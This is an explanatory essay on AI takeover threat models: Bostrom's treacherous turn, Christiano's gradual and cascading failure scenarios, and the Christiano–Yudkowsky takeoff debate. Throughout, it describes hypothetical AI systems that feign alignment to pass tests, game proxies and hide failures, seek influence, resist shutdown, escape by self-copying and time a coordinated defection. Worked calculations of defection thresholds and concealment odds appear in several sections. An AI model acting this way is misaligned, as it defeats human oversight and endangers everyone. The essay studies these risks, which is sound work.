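# Paul Christiano on gradual AI failure and the treacherous turn

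## The treacherous turn and the takeoff debate before 2019

Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher on AI risk who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Both think that a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from what its makers wanted, could permanently take control of the future away from people, but they disagree about how this would happen. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everybody within seconds. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the economy well before any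 system could kill everybody that way.

Their dispute is about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. The length of takeoff matters for safety because it affects how many powerful AI systems exist, who controls them, and how much experience people have had with them by the time one could do irreparable harm.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

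The best-known version of the view Christiano opposed comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom (2014) presents it as a story in *Superintelligence*. For some years AI runs trains, cars and military drones, mostly well, but a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic and a drone fires on civilians. Investigators trace these accidents to errors of judgement by the software, and engineers respond with more capable systems, which crash less and kill fewer bystanders. People naturally conclude that smarter AI is safer. Then a group working on general machine intelligence tests an early version in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting the outside world. The AI behaves cooperatively, and more so as the researchers make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects is in a weak position, because earlier alarms about automation proved false, large industries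 and many careers depend on going ahead, and the test results are excellent. The researchers let the AI out, and catastrophe follows.

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" involves an AI that has aims its makers would reject and understands that they can switch it off or alter it. While the AI is weak, open resistance would fail, whereas cooperation earns it trust, resources and eventually release. It therefore cooperates, and from the outside it looks just like an AI with good aims. As it grows stronger, resistance becomes more likely to succeed, until acting against people serves its aims better than continuing to please them. It then strikes without warning. Bostrom summarizes the pattern as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous."

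A simple calculation, which is not Bostrom's, shows how a misaligned AI could make the tests uninformative. Suppose the researchers start with even odds that their AI has good aims, and that an AI with good aims passes any given test 99% of the time. If a misaligned AI would pass only half the time, ten independent passes shift the odds to more than 900 to 1 in favour of good aims. But a misaligned AI that understands what the tests are for and is trying to get out would also pass 99% of the time, so the odds would stay even however many tests the AI passed.

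A similar calculation determines when the AI strikes. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and continued cooperation (including any chance to strike later on better terms) at 30. It should then attempt a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 30%. So even if its strength grows gradually, it switches abruptly from cooperating to attempting a takeover when its chance of success rises from 29% to 31%.

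Bostrom warns against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly as a plan to survive and strike later. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It could even malfunction on purpose, in a way that teaches the engineers a false lesson and leads them to trust the next system too much.

In another of his variants, the AI's final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time the only way to do that is to be helpful, pleasant and profitable. Then the AI becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its early good behaviour was a sincere pursuit of the goal as written, with no hidden plan, so examiners looking for deception at that stage would have found none.

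The philosopher John Danaher, writing at Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), explains that Bostrom uses the treacherous turn, in the chapter on whether doom is the default outcome, to answer the obvious objection that people would watch how an AI behaves before trusting it with anything important. The answer is strong, perhaps too strong, since a reader could conclude that good behaviour never counts as evidence of anything. The argument needs an AI that understands its situation, plans ahead and keeps up the pretence without slips. A system with bad aims and only some of those abilities would presumably get caught now and then. Bostrom's story includes accidents caused by poor judgement, but no AIs whose clumsy plots people discover in time.

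### Decisive strategic advantage

An AI that turns on humans must be strong enough to defeat everyone who might resist, including people with AI systems of their own. Bostrom calls the required lead a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on his book, Katja Grace (2014) gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination."

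This is why accounts of the treacherous turn usually assume one leading project with one AI. If a dozen companies had systems of roughly equal power, an AI that turned on its makers would face the other eleven, unless those turned as well. Bostrom's case for a single leader rests largely on the speed of takeoff. According to Grace's summary, he found that the front-runners in past technological races led by between a few months and a few years. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on how much progress happens in that time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. If the leader has a six-month head start and takeoff lasts two days, it finishes before the runner-up has begun. With the same head start in a thirty-year takeoff,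 the runner-up is never more than a sixtieth of the way behind, if progress is even. But Bostrom points out that if progress accelerates, a project that starts only slightly later can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The outcome also depends on other factors, such as how quickly ideas leak and whether governments seize the gains.

Christiano was already disputing this in 2014, in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies normally spread. A small group with an invention still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it usually earns most by selling or leasing what it has. Even in wartime, when selling would arm the enemy, allies share technology until only a handful of blocs remain. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete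 everyone else. That would make its budget equivalent to about ten trillion dollars of ordinary spending, which he noted was still a modest fraction of world output.

A commenter objected that a project need not outproduce the world to dominate it, since it might only have to overcome the main armies, or it could steal. Christiano replied that theft works only for a group that is better at it than everyone else, and that a suddenly rich company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to plunder the world without serious consequences. He conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in all-out conflict against the unprepared world of 2014, but said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked near. He also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability, particularly unexpected ones, would lead to a decisive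 strategic advantage, so their disagreement was about whether AI would improve that suddenly.

### "Takeoff Speeds"

Christiano took up that question in a February 2018 essay called "Takeoff Speeds". He argued for a gradual takeoff, as the economist Robin Hanson had against Yudkowsky in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

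Christiano argued that when many people are trying to make something valuable, and a slightly worse version is easier to make and nearly as useful, somebody makes the worse version first. So before anyone built an extremely capable AI system, someone would have built a slightly less capable one, which would already have changed the world almost as much. For example, before there was AI that could raise economic growth to 100% a year, there would be AI that could raise it to perhaps 50%, probably some years earlier. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already transformed.

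Few people would deny that a slightly worse AI comes first. The dispute is over whether it would be nearly as useful, a premise Yudkowsky later rejected outright. Christiano himself named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. He thought the best argument against him was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees. The biological difference between their brains is modest, yet only humans build power stations. If the system just short of general AI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use to anyone, and the next step would look like a leap.

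Christiano replied that evolution had never been selecting for the ability to do science or run an economy. That ability was a side effect of traits that helped individuals survive and reproduce, and a side effect can increase suddenly while the traits under selection change slowly. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on making their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. This is a reasonable explanation of why the chimpanzee case might mislead, but it does less to show that AI will follow the smoother path, because a single historical example fits both readings. He responded similarly to the argument that an AI able to design better AI would race ahead of everything else, saying that a worse AI would already be improving itself, only more slowly.

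To make the disagreement testable, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, since 1.19⁴ ≈ 2, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, the ordinary rate Christiano started from, doubling takes about 23 years.

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins, since output also at least doubles over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling, provided it did not shrink over the other three years. If output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 30% in successive years, it slightly more than doubles. If growth of 50% and then 100% follows, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. If growth instead stays at 3% a year until output doubles in twelve months, the takeoff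 is fast.

"Slow" is an unfortunate label for this. World economic growth of 19% a year would be unprecedented, and a four-year transition would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. One of the essay's headings is "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because in Christiano's view AI has large effects sooner, before superintelligence exists. He never meant that there would be plenty of time, and by September 2026 he thought that a very rapid acceleration might come very soon (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

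### What smooth progress would change

If Christiano was right in 2018, people would be using AI throughout the economy, and probably in armies and police forces, before any system could take over. By then they would have years of experience with weaker systems and would have had a chance to test safety methods on them. A system that tried to take over would face rivals and defenders with AI nearly as good as itself, so it could not rely on one laboratory's secret breakthrough.

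A slow takeoff also carries risks. The first well-behaved AI has to deal only with human opponents in a fast takeoff, but in a slow one it may have to compete with powerful misaligned systems already in use, perhaps while accepting safety restrictions that they lack. When a reader made this point to Christiano in 2018, he agreed that neither scenario was strictly easier.

Even if the world as a whole progresses smoothly, one project might still get far ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, yet still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive advantage. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. If progress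 were ten times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a thirty-year lead at the old pace. A project could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others published, so it wouldn't have to out-invent everyone else.

Kokotajlo later explained a flaw in this in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose the world makes ten discoveries a year and the leader is 30 ahead, which is a three-year lead. Once the world makes a hundred a year, the same 30 discoveries amount to a lead of less than four months. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, general progress helps its rivals too, and keeping a three-year lead becomes almost as hard as extending it to thirty years would have been before. The correction favours Christiano, but only to the extent that research stays public.

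### Three separate questions

The debate over whether an AI catastrophe would be "gradual" or "sudden" involves at least three questions, though people often treat them as one. Answering one does not settle the others.

- Does AI capability grow smoothly? This is the subject of "Takeoff Speeds", and world output is one way to measure it.
- Does misalignment show itself early, in failures that people can see and survive? Capability could rise along a perfectly smooth curve while every system on it hid its aims well enough to pass inspection. It could equally well rise in jumps after years of blatant misbehaviour by weak systems.
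- Is the final loss of control abrupt? A small rise in the chance of success can flip an AI from cooperation to attack, so smooth capability is compatible with a sudden end. People might also lose control by degrees, with no attack at all.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) rejected the idea that catastrophe would likely take the form of a surprise attack by a single system. He was assuming fairly smooth progress and broad deployment, and he still thought the end might come suddenly.

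## Christiano's 2019 account of gradual loss of control and joint failure

Christiano published *What failure looks like* on 17 March 2019. It describes what he expected to happen if people deployed AI widely without solving intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. In Part I, which he calls "going out with a whimper", people gradually lose control of society as AI systems get better at hitting measurable targets. In Part II, "going out with a bang", some of those systems turn out to seek power, and many of them fail or act against people at about the same time. However, he wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

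### Part I: getting what you measure

Machine learning works largely by trial and error. A system tries many actions, or predicts their results, and training keeps whatever scores best. This requires a score that arrives soon and that a computer can read. In Christiano's example, someone who wants a voter named Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would make society better requires understanding the question, because there is no such test for it. Similarly, reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than whether a life is good, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure. Christiano expected machine learning to make this worse, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

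People would try to use this power through proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about. In law enforcement, the proxies might be the number of complaints and how safe citizens say they feel. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a month and victims report half of them. If an AI system prevents 100 crimes, reports fall from 500 to 450. If it instead makes reporting so unpleasant that only 30% of victims do it, reports fall to 300 without any crime being prevented. A search for the fewest reports will favor discouraging victims. Christiano expected automated law enforcement to end up hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens.

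Human police have already done a mild version of this. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime, which affects officers' pay and promotion. According to figures Clarke took from a podcast, New York's reported crime rate was down 80% one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. The misreporting was eventually discovered.

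In Christiano's story, people also catch such problems for a while. When they notice that complaints have fallen for the wrong reason, they choose a better measure and ban the worst tactics. The city might add anonymous surveys of victims, for example, and hire auditors. But as the police systems become more complicated, people can no longer work out by themselves which measures the systems are gaming, so they give that job to AI as well. The auditing AI also learns by trial and error against something measurable, perhaps the number of irregularities it finds or public trust in its reports, and it can game that measure too. By the end, millions of systems pursuing simple goals of their own work against large attempts at repair.

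In Christiano's account, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really get richer for a time. Many sense that something is wrong, but their demands for reform are poorly aimed, and any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

Tobias Baumann, a commenter, asked why AI should make this worse, given that human organisations also chase what is easy to measure and a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue harder goals. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning as people practised it, and he thought overcoming the weakness would in some sense require solving alignment. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was more optimistic and somewhat expected people to avoid Part I by default, because they could use capable AI to improve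 their own reasoning.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

The systems in Part I pursue the targets people gave them, but those targets are wrong. Part II adds systems that seek influence for its own sake or for some unrelated purpose. Christiano later regretted the word "influence", which made readers think of persuasion. He meant power in general, including control of the military.

Training could produce such systems without anyone intending it. Training searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps those that perform well. When a reader asked why influence-seeking would help a policy survive this selection, Christiano gave the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. If it understands its situation, it can reason that it must do well in training to get paperclips later, so it does well and training keeps it. Its score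 alone cannot distinguish it from a policy that simply wants to do the task.

Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking. One reason for worry is that many different goals lead to it, while the goal the developers intended is much more specific. It is somewhat reassuring that training changes policies gradually, because a system might already be roughly doing the right thing before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But if its idea of the goal is still imperfect at that point, a small increase in influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a better understanding of the goal. In a 2019 comment, Jan Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking might require more computation than straightforward behaviour, so developers could partly suppress it by rewarding efficiency. Overall, Christiano thought influence-seeking was very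 plausible by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it. These arguments are about what training could select, and finding out how often it does so requires experiments on AI models.

Once influence-seeking systems exist, testing for good behaviour may not remove them. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. A careless test can make matters worse, because an influence-seeking system may work harder to pass it than an honest system.

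Christiano calls efforts to find and suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". They work only while the people or machines doing the policing understand something that the influence-seekers don't. When AI becomes more sophisticated than humans, AI has to do the policing too, and since it comes from the same kind of training, it might also seek influence.

For a long time none of this looks alarming, because influence-seeking systems make money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and try to make people happy. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with its customers' money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists officials' attempts to shut it down. Christiano saw no clear line between these incidents and the failures of Part I, since a system that has stopped pursuing its proxy can look much like one whose proxy has broken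 down.

People would broadly understand the danger but could not easily tell how large it was. Since reducing it might also be expensive, they might do little until they got a clear warning shot, a visible but recoverable failure. Christiano points out that careful engineering could make such a warning less likely, because people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

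### The shock and the cascade

While society could still recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail or defect at about the same time, an AI system that stops cooperating can expect people to shut it down. Once society depends on AI too heavily to recover, a system may gain more by securing its position in the aftermath of such a failure than by continuing to please its operators.

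Christiano expected the catastrophe to come during a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Society's ability to recover from AI failures varies from month to month and would first drop too low at such a time, and the same event could set off the failures. A few systems would fail in response to the shock. Their failures would disrupt the world further and push other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained for, so those systems would fail too, and frightened people would make mistakes.

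In this cascade, some failures are malfunctions and others are deliberate defections, and an observer might be unable to tell them apart as they happen. The cascade differs from an ordinary infrastructure collapse in its aftermath, when people trying to rebuild find powerful influence-seeking systems that they cannot get rid of.

Christiano also describes a quieter ending in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that nobody carries it out. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated institutions.

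In both endings, Christiano keeps the change of incentives that drives Bostrom's treacherous turn. Daniel Kokotajlo noted the match in the comments, where Zack M. Davis also described Part II as the classic treacherous turn happening "piecemeal across Society". Bostrom's AI must be strong enough to defeat everyone, but a system in Christiano's story, as one of many, only has to expect that people will be unable to recover once enough others have failed. Spreading the turn over many systems also means that some misalignment probably becomes visible in the scattered incidents that come first.

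Christiano writes that entrenched influence-seeking can still lead to a "rapid phase transition" from the world of Part I to one in which humans have no control at all. If takeoff is fast enough, AI won't have spread through the economy beforehand, and his expectations start to resemble the older story he rejects, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

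### How much force is involved

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, complained in the comments that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking that robot armies would not seize the world. He cited a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews took Part I to mean that humans become irrelevant and Part II to mean that machines become very good at influencing people. Shulman thought readers should understand that both parts end with AI systems controlling the means of force and taking everything from humanity.

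Christiano accepted most of this. He agreed that the article had misread him, that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II, and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he did not want to make the armies the main focus. He expected failure to come before AI could defeat a united humanity in a clean war, because there are easier ways to lose, and he worried that talk of armies would make unity look like a solution when it would only delay failure.

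On Part I, Christiano thought people could probably build systems that avoid killing anyone, for instance by training them to take actions that lead to videos people find acceptable. Shulman replied that Christiano had written about AI systems that would tamper with the cameras. Christiano answered that he had been describing what happens if nobody solves the problem. He expected people to do fairly well, so he thought the most likely failures were near misses, in which people prevent the crudest kinds of cheating for a long time.

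Even so, he agreed that a robot takeover would follow shortly after people lost control, perhaps on the order of a year later. He called Part I misleading in this respect. It describes the last period in which people could still have acted, but that period might look brief to an outsider. He wrote that if the world is unrecognisable by 2050, it is not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049.

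Christiano's account is therefore much less gradual than its reputation suggests. The "slow-rolling catastrophe" of Part I may take a year or so of calendar time, during which AI is changing the world extremely fast. That is slower than an attack that succeeds in seconds, but still fast compared with how quickly legislatures and courts act.

### Why the systems might not police each other

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether many influence-seeking systems would fail jointly. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police one another and make society more robust. He compared them to world leaders. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely, because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate.

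Wei Dai answered that a catastrophe might still be the faster or safer way for AI systems to gain power. The systems might expect humans to organise eventually and take back what they had lost, or they might see a chance to seize human property in the confusion. He added that they might not need strong coordination, since many military commanders in China's warlord era became independent rulers without any binding agreement to act together. Dai thought that today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because they would gain little that they don't already have.

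The warlord example shows that a joint defection doesn't need a joint plan. A public shock could largely take the place of one, since every system would learn at the same time that the authorities are weak. But the warlords also fought each other, and an AI system that would have to fight its rivals after a collapse might prefer the existing order. Ngo replied that everything depended on whether a group of systems large enough to cause a catastrophe could coordinate while others opposed it. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He agreed that the threshold would probably be crossed eventually if alignment remained unsolved, but he was unsure because this depended on factors such as whether attack is easier than defence and how many powerful systems are mostly aligned.

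Another commenter, niplav, noticed that the systems that turn first may gain an advantage over the rest, but they also alert people to the danger. If this is right, failed attempts should often come before a joint failure, unless the systems are unusually patient.

Ngo later returned to the post looking for examples to quote and found it "all very vague", which lowered his confidence in the scenario. He wrote that the passage about the cascade did not constrain his expectations about what the automated systems would be doing, or distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. He asked whether AI would have to control armies or only basic infrastructure, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. Christiano had conceded in the post that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. That is a fair reason not to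 insist on one set of details, but Ngo was asking for the conditions under which recovery becomes impossible, and the argument of Part II depends on those conditions.

### Whether Part I could be permanent by itself

If people could always change course, the world of Part I would be a bad period in history rather than a permanent loss. Clarke proposed five mechanisms that might stop them.

- Competition: a company or police department that gives up a badly aimed AI system falls behind those that keep theirs.
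- Regulatory capture: people who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions.
- Ambiguity: the available statistics look good, because the systems are optimising them, while the critics have only a vague sense that life is getting worse.
- Dependency: society cannot run without the systems, and people no longer learn the skills to replace them.
- Opposition: the systems themselves resist correction, since being corrected would lower their scores.

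Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. The Māori were the only people there in 1769. Individual tribes had good reason to trade land for guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, and early trade made the Māori better off. In 1848 alone, the British bought more than 30% of the country for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war, and by 1872 they had substantial control over the country's future.

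Clarke used the first three mechanisms to explain why people would be slow to act, and dependency and opposition to explain why the loss would be permanent. Dependency alone seems too weak to make it permanent. Clarke compared AI to electricity, which no society would give up even if research showed that it was harmful in the long run. But dependence on electricity does not stop engineers from repairing the grid. Something must also prevent people from repairing the AI. In New Zealand, the opposition came from the British, who had aims of their own and the power to enforce them.

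How strongly AI systems would resist reform depends on how general they are. Clarke notes that a police AI whose only task is to minimise complaints by the end of the day has no reason to run a long campaign against reform, though it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into better AI.

Christiano later said, in remarks a commenter copied under *What failure looks like*, that the catastrophic versions of Part I were a subset or a different framing of misaligned power-seeking, and that this was the main way the problem would become locked in. In a more detailed failure story from April 2021, he imagined people adding ever more cameras, audits and sensors until AI systems seized the sensors, fed them good news forever, and stopped or killed anyone who tried to intervene. He thought this story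 was unusually pessimistic about how hard alignment is and unusually optimistic about how competently society would respond.

Shulman had reached a similar conclusion in 2019. He thought the middle ground of Part I was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, and people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything. But he thought it possible that AI would take over some countries while others kept control of their own machines and armies.

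### "Gradual Disempowerment" and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. It claims that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who might refuse to shoot. If AI does the work, pays most of the taxes and staffs the police, that need weakens. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens.

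Fixing one of these systems may weaken another. For example, if the government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens who no longer have jobs, those citizens have an income but become dependent on the government just when it no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think this drift could continue even while every AI system follows its instructions.

The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If human labour becomes worthless, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and well-aligned AI could invest for them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advisers warning them of what was coming, and they are few enough to make a deal. The critique argues that the convincing versions of the case for gradual disempowerment either rely on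 misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in charge. Its rough guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It treats a world of mildly misaligned AI that does not seek power as a more serious possibility, and likens it to Christiano's whimper. But it doubts that this could last, because millions of fast AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime and would probably either succeed or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

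Owning capital protects people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were another human elite, so the example does not show that people as a whole can lose power. The critics are probably right that everyone could be permanently disempowered only if AI systems did not serve even their owners. But for the billions of people who own little, it may not matter much whether a machine or a small elite has taken control.

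Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger, but he thinks they omit feedback that would slow it, such as political mobilisation against AI. This is a little unfair, since they do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, though they mostly give reasons why resistance would fail. Christiano also dealt with resistance briefly in 2019, saying he expected populist movements to be badly directed and cautious states to fall behind. Jedlička thinks that social conflict could reverse or redirect the trend, perhaps suddenly and before very advanced AI arrives. Conflict might save people in Part I by forcing them to act while they still could, but if it came later, it could be the shock that starts the cascade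 in Part II.

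## The dispute with Yudkowsky, 2021–2022

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on "Takeoff Speeds" in a chatroom, and he and Christiano then argued about it there. In most of the commentary, Yudkowsky disputes the premise that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as much effect on the world. In one short passage, he argues instead about when an AI would choose to act. This second argument matters more for Christiano's 2019 account because it would hold even if AI improved as smoothly as Christiano expected.

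### The concealment argument

Yudkowsky granted that an AI able to hide 95% of the meaning of its acts from its programmers will come before one able to hide all of it, though perhaps by only two hours. But he expected the earlier AI to do nothing, because it would not want to be caught. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's transcript, the AI with 95% concealment "bides its time" and the one with 100% concealment strikes. The ability to hide grows smoothly, but people see nothing until the attack.

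A small improvement in an AI's ability to hide its actions can greatly increase its chance of taking over. Suppose, in an example that is not Yudkowsky's, that a takeover requires 50 separate steps and people will stop it if they notice any of them. An AI that hides each step 95% of the time succeeds about 8% of the time. At 99% it succeeds about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%.

Christiano did not address this argument directly in the conversation. He answered more generally that whatever the world-ending AI does, earlier systems "could do practically the same thing", only more slowly. If one AI could "foom" (the participants' word for runaway self-improvement) in a day, he argued, then years earlier another could have done it in a month, so the earlier AI would have foomed first.

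This is a good reply to someone who expects the ability to appear suddenly. It is weaker against the concealment argument, because a slower takeover gives people longer to notice. If they have a 5% chance of detecting it each day, a one-day takeover escapes detection 95% of the time and a thirty-day takeover only about 21% of the time. The slower AI might therefore have the ability and never use it. Christiano's reply also needs the premise that some of the earlier systems would try anyway.

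### What the two mostly argued about

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the autumn's conversations as a series. MIRI's index (2021) has fourteen entries in its three main parts, and treacherous turns come up only once in the summaries, for a conversation that did not include Christiano. He and Yudkowsky spent most of their time on economic growth, the history of Go programs, investment in chips, and whether humans outthink chimpanzees mainly because of brain size.

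Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, joined them on 21 September. Christiano suggested measuring how long a given AI would need to foom without human help, and guessed that this time was halving roughly every year. At that pace, an AI able to foom in two years would exist about thirteen years before one that needed two hours, because the difference is about thirteen halvings. Yudkowsky expected a threshold instead, like the one in a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average but grows without limit if it leads to 1.001.

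Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November, when a new program called EfficientZero learned Atari games from far less play than its predecessors. Yudkowsky thought this might refute Christiano's view. One estimate they discussed was that the older method would have needed four times as much data. Christiano answered that a fourfold gain in a year was not very surprising on a benchmark that few people worked on. But he agreed that his view depended on transformative AI coming out of a crowded, well-funded line of research, and that a big application of a clever idea from a neglected field would count against it. In another conversation among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why the fact that innovations usually have little impact should be evidence about whether a much better algorithm exists.

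These disagreements are about capability. Christiano said on 21 September that the basic reason to fear misaligned AI was "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed". He also said that being smart enough to foom and wanting to foom were "pretty different". That remark separates the question they were debating from the question of when an AI turns on people, but neither of them built on it.

### Yudkowsky's stages of a treacherous turn

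The fullest discussion of defection in the series is between Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and now funds work on AI risk. Tallinn asked what the start of a treacherous turn would look like in an AI during training, and Yudkowsky described several phases.

In the first phase, the AI has worked out that taking over would serve its aims but has not realised that it should hide this. He gave better than even odds that such a phase would occur. The AI then learns enough about its operators to conceal its plans and wait. At some point it might escape, for example by copying itself onto the internet, though he expected a sensible AI to put this off until it was very confident. Even once it had a 90% chance of winning, it would keep waiting as long as delay improved its odds with little downside, and people would not know that they were already doomed.

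So Yudkowsky allowed that misalignment might show itself early, but he expected people to waste the evidence. He thought operators who saw an AI openly plotting would find a reason to continue, perhaps after training away the visible signs. When the AI began to hide its plotting, they would conclude that the training had worked. He doubted that even a disaster would lead to useful action, since Covid-19 had killed 600,000 Americans by then and changed institutions very little.

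Tallinn found it hard to picture how a real program would go from plotting to hiding its thoughts. Open plotting looked to him like ordinary search in which humans are part of the environment. An AI that hides its thoughts also needs a model of itself and of the tools people use to inspect it, and he could not see how to code even a toy example. Yudkowsky agreed that this was harder, but he thought there was a simpler route. If developers train an AI against every bad thought they can detect, they may be left with the ones they can't, without the AI having to devise the disguise itself. He also thought that training on human writing would make the hiding phase come sooner, because so much of that writing involves people guessing what others think.

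### One threshold or many

Adding a cost of failure to the earlier calculation of when an AI strikes helps to show when early failures would give warning. This version is also an illustration and does not come from either side. Suppose continued cooperation is worth C to an AI, a successful defection is worth V, and a failed one costs it L. If its chance of success is p, defection has an expected value of pV − (1 − p)L. It should therefore defect when

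p > (C + L) / (V + L).

With V = 100, C = 40 and L = 20, the threshold is 60/120, or 50%. C includes whatever the AI expects to gain by waiting, so an AI whose odds are improving has a high threshold. An AI that expects its developers to erase it tomorrow may have a C of zero, which lowers the threshold to 20/120, or about 17%.

For ten systems whose values of C run from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, the thresholds run from 17% to 92%. If p rises slowly for all of them, the first system defects when p is just over 17% and fails about five times in six. The second tries at 25% and the third at 33%. People will probably see at least one failed attempt before any succeeds, but they have to act on it. If they do nothing and the attempts are independent, there is a 58% chance that one of the first three succeeds.

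Ten identical systems with C = 40 all have a threshold of 50%, so none of them attempts a takeover when p is 49%, and all of them do when it is 51%. Nobody sees a failed takeover before then, even though p has risen smoothly.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made an argument of this kind in a separate exchange with Rohin Shah. He expected advanced AI systems to resemble one another, because developers would copy the same expensive training or build new systems from old ones. If one was deceptive, the others probably would be too, and with similar goals. They could then wait and defect together, as in Christiano's cascade, without any warning shot. Shah replied that AI systems fine-tuned for different jobs might have different aims even if they shared an algorithm. He also thought Hubinger was assuming that AI systems as a group would jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to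 carrying out a coordinated takeover, and that similarity did not imply such a jump.

Hubinger has the stronger argument about takeovers. The identical systems in the example suddenly choose to act differently, all together, without any jump in capability. Another participant compared them to a ship's crew that keeps quiet about a mutiny until it is strong enough to win. Shah accepted that people might never see a failed takeover before a successful one, and put the chance of seeing a failed one first at only 20%, assuming smooth progress and no solution to the problem by then.

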